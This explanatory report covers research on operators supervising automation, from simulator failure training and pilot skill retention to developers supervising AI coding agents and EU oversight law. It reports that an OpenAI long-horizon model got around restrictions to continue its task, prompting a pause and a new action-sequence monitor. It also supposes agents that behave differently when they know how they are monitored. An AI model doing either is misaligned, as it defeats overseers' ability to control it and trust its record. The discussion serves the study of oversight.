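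## Tests of training, manual practice and better alerts

The Patriot crew at Dhahran didn't know how many hours a battery could safely run, and a short message could have given them that figure. In most of the other accidents, the operators lacked something a message can't provide, such as the habit of checking a machine that nearly always works or the skill to take over when it stops. Trainers try to build both by showing people failures in advance and having them practise by hand. Designers have changed alarms and displays to make failures easier to notice, and regulators have set up confidential reporting so that crews can learn from each other's discoveries. Of these measures, researchers have tested failure training most carefully, but nearly always on students in simulators.

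### Showing trainees a failure

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. The aid sounds an alarm when a subsystem develops a fault, then diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. An operator who relies on the alarm may miss a fault if the alarm fails to sound, which researchers call an omission error. If she accepts a wrong diagnosis and orders the wrong repair, she makes a commission error. To check the aid, she has to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which displays its reading for ten seconds, so the researchers can count her checks directly.

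In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned 23 engineering students that a diagnostic aid could fail. During training, about half of the students also had two faults that the aid didn't detect, and the experimenters made sure they noticed these misses. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth and the thirteenth.

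| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone had little effect. By the second missed fault, the students who had only heard the warning had nearly caught up with those who had been trained, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first fault. People therefore learned from the training what they would otherwise have learned from their first failure on the job, which is very valuable if the first silent failure can put a ship aground.

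Training with missed faults didn't make students better at checking the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify one. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, trainees who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system any more closely while the alarm was silent.

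Bahner and colleagues had about a dozen people in each group, so they could have missed a modest general improvement. Still, both experiments suggest that people learn to check the function they have seen fail. The Royal Majesty's officers had learned a similarly narrow lesson from GPS failures that always came with a loud alarm.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover failures of every function. Trainers can cover only the failures they already know about, so this training helps least with the new flaw that appears at the end of a discovery-compensation cycle.

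A later experiment tested 45 people a week after they had trained with a diagnostic aid. The aid was reliable for some, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. Those whose aid had missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training also led the groups to trust the aid to different degrees, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

### How long the lesson lasts

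*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested whether the effect of one failure wears off as the aid goes on working. In the second experiment, 88 students used the aid for either half an hour or two hours. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early error accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't.

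Among those who worked for two hours, the early error lowered trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking didn't decline as trust returned. They looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the group without an early error, and the difference lasted the whole session. This suggests that operators can keep checking a machine without staying suspicious of it.

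More checking wouldn't have prevented every error. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it, so a trainer who counted checks would have rated them as careful. But four of the five couldn't correctly report what they had seen, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing".

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 literature review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was less hopeful. It concluded that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's advice without weighing the other evidence. The experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. Experiencing a failure beforehand made people less likely to overlook a silent fault in one experiment and less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis in another,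 but it didn't eliminate either error.

None of these experiments followed people for longer than a week. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, retested people after eight months, but they studied a different kind of training. They taught 25 people to manage faults in a similar life-support simulation, either by following set procedures or by understanding how the parts interact. Seventeen came back for the retest without having practised, and they didn't show the general decline the researchers expected. When faults were complex, people concentrated more on the main task at the expense of the others. The result shows that people can remember how to handle a fault for months, but not that they would still look for one. The eight who didn't return may also have forgotten more.

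### Which flying skills survive automation

Airline pilots use automation for years rather than hours, so they are a better group for studying the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator, where the researchers took away different parts of the automation. A second pilot followed instructions but didn't point out mistakes.

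The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. On the approach to the airport they made few significant errors, even without the flight director. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when a lot happens quickly. Without the flight director they strayed more than 10 knots from 38% of the assigned speeds, compared with 6% when they had it. (The article's text reverses these two conditions, but its table and its odds ratio of 9 agree.)

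Casner and colleagues had pilots navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer and its map. Keeping track of the flight was much harder for them.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
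| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made errors because they didn't keep checking the chart and working out what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

The pilots also had trouble with faulty instruments. The researchers secretly disabled the warnings and made one altimeter show the wrong altitude. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust.

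Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots flew before they used automation, so they inferred the losses from differences between skills. They cite stronger evidence from 1971, when Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills held up well, while memory for procedures and other mental skills declined significantly. According to Casner and colleagues, American rules reflect this pattern by letting a pilot who flies alone by sight go almost two years without practice, but one who flies by instruments only six months.

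Students who were still learning showed a different pattern from the pilots. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students managed faults by hand, then most worked with one of three aids, and finally they all went back to manual work. Manual fault handling improved with practice in every group except the one whose aid carried out the repair steps itself. Everyone kept getting better at diagnosis. The pilots' manual control may have lasted because they had learned it thoroughly long before they were tested. The student experiment also suggests that letting the machine recommend a step and the operator carry it out could remedy the problem without extra training time.

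### What manual practice should include

The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. How much this helps depends on what the pilot turns off, because a pilot who follows the flight director by hand mostly practises the skill least likely to fade. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study at least sometimes flew without the autopilot, but only two also turned off the flight director, and none practised navigating by beacons alone.

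Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots practise navigation and fault diagnosis more often, perhaps on an ordinary computer, or follow the automation's work more actively. They had some evidence for the second idea. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those who thought more about things unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed indicator failed (0.76). But nobody assigned pilots to pay more or less attention, and pilots who find navigation easy may also be better at concentrating. Casner and colleagues themselves doubted that people can get much better at following a system that seldom fails.

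They also found that pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures in regular training handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. This may be because the airlines were repeating a few familiar failures, as Air France did with its exercise just after take-off.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined real work by doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The four Polish centres in the study had introduced software to point out possible growths during the examination. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

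*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The review mentions the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends. In a comment that Science Media Centre España (2025) republished from its British counterpart, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that colonoscopies had increased from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could have caused the decline. Doctors in a hurry might well find fewer growths whether or not they had used AI.

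The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. That makes a problem at one hospital a less likely explanation, but a busier season could have affected all four centres. The researchers were surprised that rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. Regression to the mean could explain this, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

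If AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively because they had got used to the software pointing things out, and the researchers described a change in behaviour. The doctors were also still getting practice without the software, averaging 34 each of the 648 unaided examinations. Occasional unaided work may therefore not be enough to preserve performance, which is a reason to measure what people do in practice sessions as well as counting the sessions.

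### Alarms that state how likely a hazard is

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a near-certain hazard and a doubtful one. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed the likelihood alarm, which has at least two grades, such as "warning" for a probable hazard and "caution" for a possible one.

The alarm in the earlier example sounded 1,099 times in a million periods, and 99 of the alarms were real. Suppose designers split the same alarms like this:

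| | Alarms | Real hazards | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 150 | 80 | 53% |
| Caution | 949 | 19 | 2% |

Checking a warning is worthwhile if missing a hazard is more than about twice as bad as making a check. For a caution, missing a hazard must be more than about 50 times as bad. Suppose it is 30 times as bad. Checking all 1,099 alarms catches 99 hazards, for a net benefit equal to 99 × 30 − 1,099 = 1,871 checks. Checking only the 150 warnings catches 80 hazards and misses the other 19, but the net benefit is larger, at 80 × 30 − 150 = 2,250 checks.

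If missing a hazard is as bad as making 1,000 checks, the operator should check every caution too, and the grades only help the operator decide which alarm to check first. Likelihood alarms should therefore save the most work when hazards are moderately serious. When the hazard is a possible collision with a mountain, crews could dangerously learn to ignore cautions.

Experiments on graded alerts have given mixed results. Rebecca Wiczorek and Manzey reported in 2014 that people trusted a likelihood alarm, which grades its alerts, more than an ordinary one. They also complied with its alarms more and did better at responding to alerts and at a second task. When people could check the raw data, checking hurt their performance on the second task with the ordinary alarm but not with the graded one, which suggests that the grades reduced the work of checking. However, Wickens and Colcombe found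 no benefit when they gave their student pilots three levels of alert instead of two. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people would come to ignore the lower grade.

### Showing where data come from and how old they are

A display can also help an operator judge how reliable information is when no alarm sounds. For instance, a ship's chart could show that its position comes from dead reckoning and that the last satellite fix is six hours old. An automatic radar plot could show how many seconds of tracking a predicted path is based on.

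The case for such displays comes mainly from accidents, which also give a reason for caution. The Royal Majesty's receiver showed the source of its position in small letters, but the officers, like the students who looked at contradictory readings, didn't take it in. Larger letters might have helped, but people can stop noticing a label that is always there. A display would probably be safer if it changed what the officer uses, for example by replacing the ship's sharp position mark with a circle that grows as the last fix gets older.

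At half a knot of unmeasured drift, the circle's radius would be half a mile after one hour and about 17 miles after 33. The officer wouldn't need to remember what "DR" meant to see that the ship might be near the shoals. The drawback is that the circle adds clutter, and officers may learn to ignore it if it is usually large and the ship is usually in the middle of it. Designers would therefore need to test it over months, not just in a short demonstration.

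### From a private report to a shared repair

Training and displays help only with flaws known to someone who can act on them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had thought their approach clearance meant they could descend at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

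The FAA created a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator. NASA's analysts read each report, may phone the pilot for details and then remove anything that identifies the pilot. They can compare the report with others and send an alert to the manufacturer, airport or authority that could fix the problem. They also publish reports, so one crew's workaround can become a procedure for others.

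The phone call is useful because crews often leave the most important details out of their reports. An analyst who spoke to the pilots of the Lion Air flight to Jakarta could have asked how they had stopped the nose from dropping. But the aircraft took off again the next morning, much too soon for a national reporting system to help. Urgent faults still need a good entry in the maintenance log.

Reporting systems also depend on what people choose to report. If Air France's later search of its flight recordings was complete, its pilots' safety reports had covered only 60% of the airspeed incidents. A report doesn't guarantee that the problem will be fixed. Airbus kept its classification of the iced probes despite repeated reports from airlines, and NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert.

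Most evidence that confidential reporting works comes from cases in which a report led to a correction. These cases show that reporting can work, but not how many accidents it prevents, because an engineer's inspection or a complaint to the manufacturer might have led to the same correction.

### How the remedies compare

This section ranks remedies by how well the evidence shows that they change what operators do. The remedies with the best evidence of cause and effect have the least evidence from real workplaces.

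| Rank and remedy | Evidence for it | Time covered | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training with failures | Several experiments, with benefits mostly limited to the function that failed | Up to a week | Simulators only |
| 2. Likelihood alarms | Experiments with mixed results | Single sessions | Simulators only |
| 3. Manual practice | Studies of which skills last, but no comparison of pilots assigned more or less practice | Months for retention, years of past automation use | Mostly simulators, plus the colonoscopy study |
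| 4. Confidential reporting | Individual cases | Decades | Real operations |
| 5. Displays of source and age | Accidents in which such information was missing or overlooked | None | No trial |

Manual practice ranks third because Casner and colleagues and the Polish researchers studied the problem it is meant to solve more than they studied practice itself. Confidential reporting might still save more lives than any measure ranked above it, because it can reveal a flaw that no trainer or designer has thought of.

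Airlines could improve the evidence on failure training fairly cheaply, because their pilots already return to the simulator at regular intervals. An airline could give a randomly chosen half of its pilots an unannounced silent failure in one session, then test all its pilots with a different silent failure in the next. The airline would learn whether the habit of checking lasts for months and whether it extends to a fault the pilots haven't seen.

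## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Software developers were the first large group to use agents, so most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programming.

### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an error in a shop's payment software. She can have it ask permission before each action, watch it work and interrupt if it starts editing the wrong file, or review the finished change, which developers call a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. Approving each action gives her the most control but takes the most attention. Reviewing only the finished change takes less attention, but it comes too late for actions that have already had an effect, such as sending an email to a customer.

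Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turn the requests off.

These requests are like an alarm that is nearly always false. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes five seconds to read, a developer spends about 83 minutes to stop one harmful action. That time is well spent if the action would delete the shop's customer records, but not if it would only spoil a draft.

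### How habits changed with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) The rate nearly doubled, although The Decoder, a news site, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

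These figures may partly reflect which users stayed with the product. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, as some of the Volvo drivers may have done with Pilot Assist. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

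Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise in interruptions because these figures cover different people and count interventions per session while the product was improving.

### Complacency or a different way of watching

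Experienced users may have become complacent and let the agent run because it usually works. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that these users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This would explain why they interrupt more often, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt.

However, the move to automatic approval probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users have a fixed interruption rate with automatic approval and another without it, and experience only raises the share of sessions with automatic approval from 20% to 40%. To match Anthropic's figures, users would have to interrupt in 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. A gap that large is possible, but it seems more likely that the tasks or the users' habits also changed. Anthropic could check by publishing the two rates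 separately.

More frequent interruptions don't rule out complacency, since they may still miss the actions that matter. About 32% of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of turns, a user who interrupts 9% of turns at random will stop only about 9% of the harmful ones, while a user who interrupts just as often but targets the harmful ones could stop them all.

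The following measurements would help separate the two explanations:

| Measurement | If users become complacent | If users watch for trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions they stop | Falls with experience | Stays the same or rises |
| Time from a harmful action to the interruption | Gets longer | Stays the same or gets shorter |
| Where they interrupt | No more often at risky steps | Mostly at risky steps |
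| Mistakes discovered after the session | Become more common | Don't become more common |

Researchers would need to follow the same users over time and give them similar tasks. They could ask volunteers to work with an agent that occasionally makes a harmless planted mistake, much as Bahner and colleagues did with their diagnostic aid. From ordinary usage records, researchers can tell when somebody interrupted, but not whether a user who didn't interrupt was reading the screen.

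In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step is impractical when there are many. Both figures are probably too high, because the Anthropic model used to label the actions sometimes classified them as involving a person when they didn't.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

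A supervisor may also check less because there is too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as created by AI. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

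| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Multiplying the share of pull requests with a written comment by the growth in volume suggests that the number with comments rose by about two-thirds, while the number without them roughly quadrupled. This looks more like reviewers reaching the limit of their capacity than becoming complacent. Reviewers who approved without comment may also have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

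Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But He and colleagues say these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. Developers don't reverse a change because of a flaw nobody has found, and less human review means fewer chances to find it. The company was also unusually favourable to AI use, with no limits on developers' tool budgets. Busier reviewers elsewhere might behave differently.

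Other developers report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the extra work can cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

Having AI help with reviewing doesn't necessarily reduce the load on reviewers. *Level Up!* found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that adopting GitHub's AI reviewer increased maintainers' workload by about 14%. Projects received substantially more pull requests in the first month after adopting it, which may explain part of the increase. Contributors who expect quicker reviews may submit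 more work, using up the time the tool saves.

### OpenAI's pause and restored access

An organisation can also respond by changing the agent and the tools for supervising it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a discovery-compensation cycle at the company. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In several incidents, the model got around restrictions to continue its task. Tests before internal release hadn't revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access.

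It then made several changes:

1. It turned the observed failures into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions.
3. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.
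4. It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the agent had done.

OpenAI tested the safeguards on a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In its 20 July post, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored limited access.

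OpenAI is describing its own work here, and it gives no figures for how many actions the monitor caught or missed. The new tests also came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, so they have the same limitation as training pilots on familiar faults. Still, people who could change the model quickly learned of the incidents, because the users and developers worked for the same company. The pilots who flew the Lion Air aircraft to Jakarta had no such direct way to report problems to Boeing.

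The monitor could start another cycle. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. If most pauses are false alarms, users may learn to press "continue" without looking. OpenAI could watch for this by recording how long users examine a paused session before resuming it. If OpenAI makes the monitor less sensitive, the monitor may miss more real problems.

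### How far the comparison with crews holds

Rare failures pose much the same problem for an agent's supervisor as for a ship's officer. A developer sees an agent write faulty code often enough to learn to check for it, but she may never see the agent take a serious action without permission, so she gets little practice in noticing when it does. Like the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiments, she may learn to check only for the kind of failure she has seen.

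People may also check agents' work less over time for similar reasons, though overload can have the same effect. A developer who now writes little code may lose some of the skill she needs to review it, as airline pilots seem to have lost some of their ability to navigate without the computer.

Workarounds can stay private too. If a developer finds that an agent forgets an instruction after an hour, she may repeat it every 50 minutes and tell nobody. Anthropic has a better chance of noticing this than the maker of the anaesthetists' monitor had, because it can analyse millions of sessions automatically. But it can't reliably connect separate requests from other companies' agents into one session, so it would still miss many workarounds.

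Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Aircraft types stay in service for decades, while the company that He and colleagues studied gained access to three new Anthropic models between September 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If a new model arrives every ten weeks, an average user would spend 200 hours with each and have a 55% chance of never seeing a failure that occurs on average once in 333 hours. If she did see it, what she learned might soon be out of date. Tesla owners have a milder version of this problem when an update changes how the car drives. Some knowledge lasts longer, such as which files in a project are dangerous to change.

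An agent's failures can also depend on chance, the wording of a request and the files the agent has read. When OpenAI repeated tasks in which its model had misbehaved, the model didn't necessarily misbehave again. This makes it hard for a supervisor to learn what works. Suppose an agent ignores an instruction one time in ten. If the supervisor rewords it and the next ten attempts go well, she may think the new wording solved the problem, but the old wording also had a 35% chance of producing ten good attempts in a row.

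Most of the automation that crews supervise fails at the same rate whether or not anyone is checking it. A loose antenna cable, for example, is no more likely to separate when the officer leaves the room. But an AI agent may act differently when it has information about how people monitor it. A good record under observation would then be weak evidence of how it acts unobserved, and a supervisor who always checks at the same points could miss most of its faults. Unpredictable checks would help, but the theory of rational sampling would need to allow for a fault rate that changes with the checking.

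One person may also supervise many agents. If each agent needs three minutes of attention every half hour, ten agents take up all of the supervisor's time, and any that need help at the same moment must wait. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author reviewed pull requests in public AI projects. The rate was about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use, but fell below 30% for those from "fleet operators", who direct many agents. Some of that gap may have other causes, since the rate for fleet operators was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

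Rail signallers are probably a better comparison than a ship's crew because they supervise many trains at once. But a signaller has a timetable that shows where each train should go, while a supervisor of ten agents may not know what a correct result looks like until she has studied the task herself.

Mistakes by a programming agent are often easier to correct than mistakes at sea, because developers can test code before release and reverse a bad change. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform for other companies were irreversible. As Anthropic points out, checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so developers' habits could be a poor guide to supervision there.

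### What Article 14 asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some AI used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings, as well as AI in certain regulated products. An agent that only helps a company write ordinary software would usually not count as high-risk.

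The provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

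For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities, among others. The second check helps most if the two people use different information. If each person would overlook 30% of false matches, two people working independently would both miss 9% of them. If they defer to the same computer score, they could still miss close to 30%.

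Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice that regulators ensure people can effectively monitor agents and intervene, rather than prescribe approval at each step. Anthropic has an interest in this advice because it sells agents that are more useful when they stop less often, but its evidence of approval fatigue does support the advice.

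The AI Act's requirement about automation bias is weaker than it may seem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) warns that providers may treat it as a duty to notify people that the bias exists. The experiments on failure training suggest that such a notice would do little, because a warning alone helped students much less than encountering a fault that the automation missed during training.

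Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for keeping overseers aware of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload and the working environment. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, but Article 14 doesn't make it responsible for their awareness of the bias. For example, a provider could supply an excellent display, but overseers might still be prone to automation bias if the organisation gives each of them 400 cases a day.

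These duties don't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes delays in choosing national authorities and in publishing the technical standards and tools that companies need to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as those in education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

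### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a legal and technology scholar, studied 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, then blame that person when she doesn't. Uber similarly relied on a test driver in Tempe to compensate for weaknesses in its software.

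Working conditions can make the problem worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green wants institutions to take more of the responsibility, though he doesn't conclude that governments should simply abandon human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before the system could be adopted.

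There is a good argument for keeping rules like Article 14 alongside such a process. A stop button and clear information about a system's limits are useful even if overseers miss many errors, and some providers might leave them out without a legal duty. An overseer with the authority to reject an output can also handle cases nobody foresaw. Green's objection is much stronger against a rule that only requires a person to sign off on each decision, because an agency can satisfy that rule without giving the person the time or information to disagree.

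His demand for evidence matters because oversight can also add errors. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. An overseer who corrects 30% of the wrong decisions but also reverses 5% of the right ones removes 30 errors and adds 45. If she reverses only 1% of the right ones, she adds nine errors, for a net reduction of 21. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure either rate.
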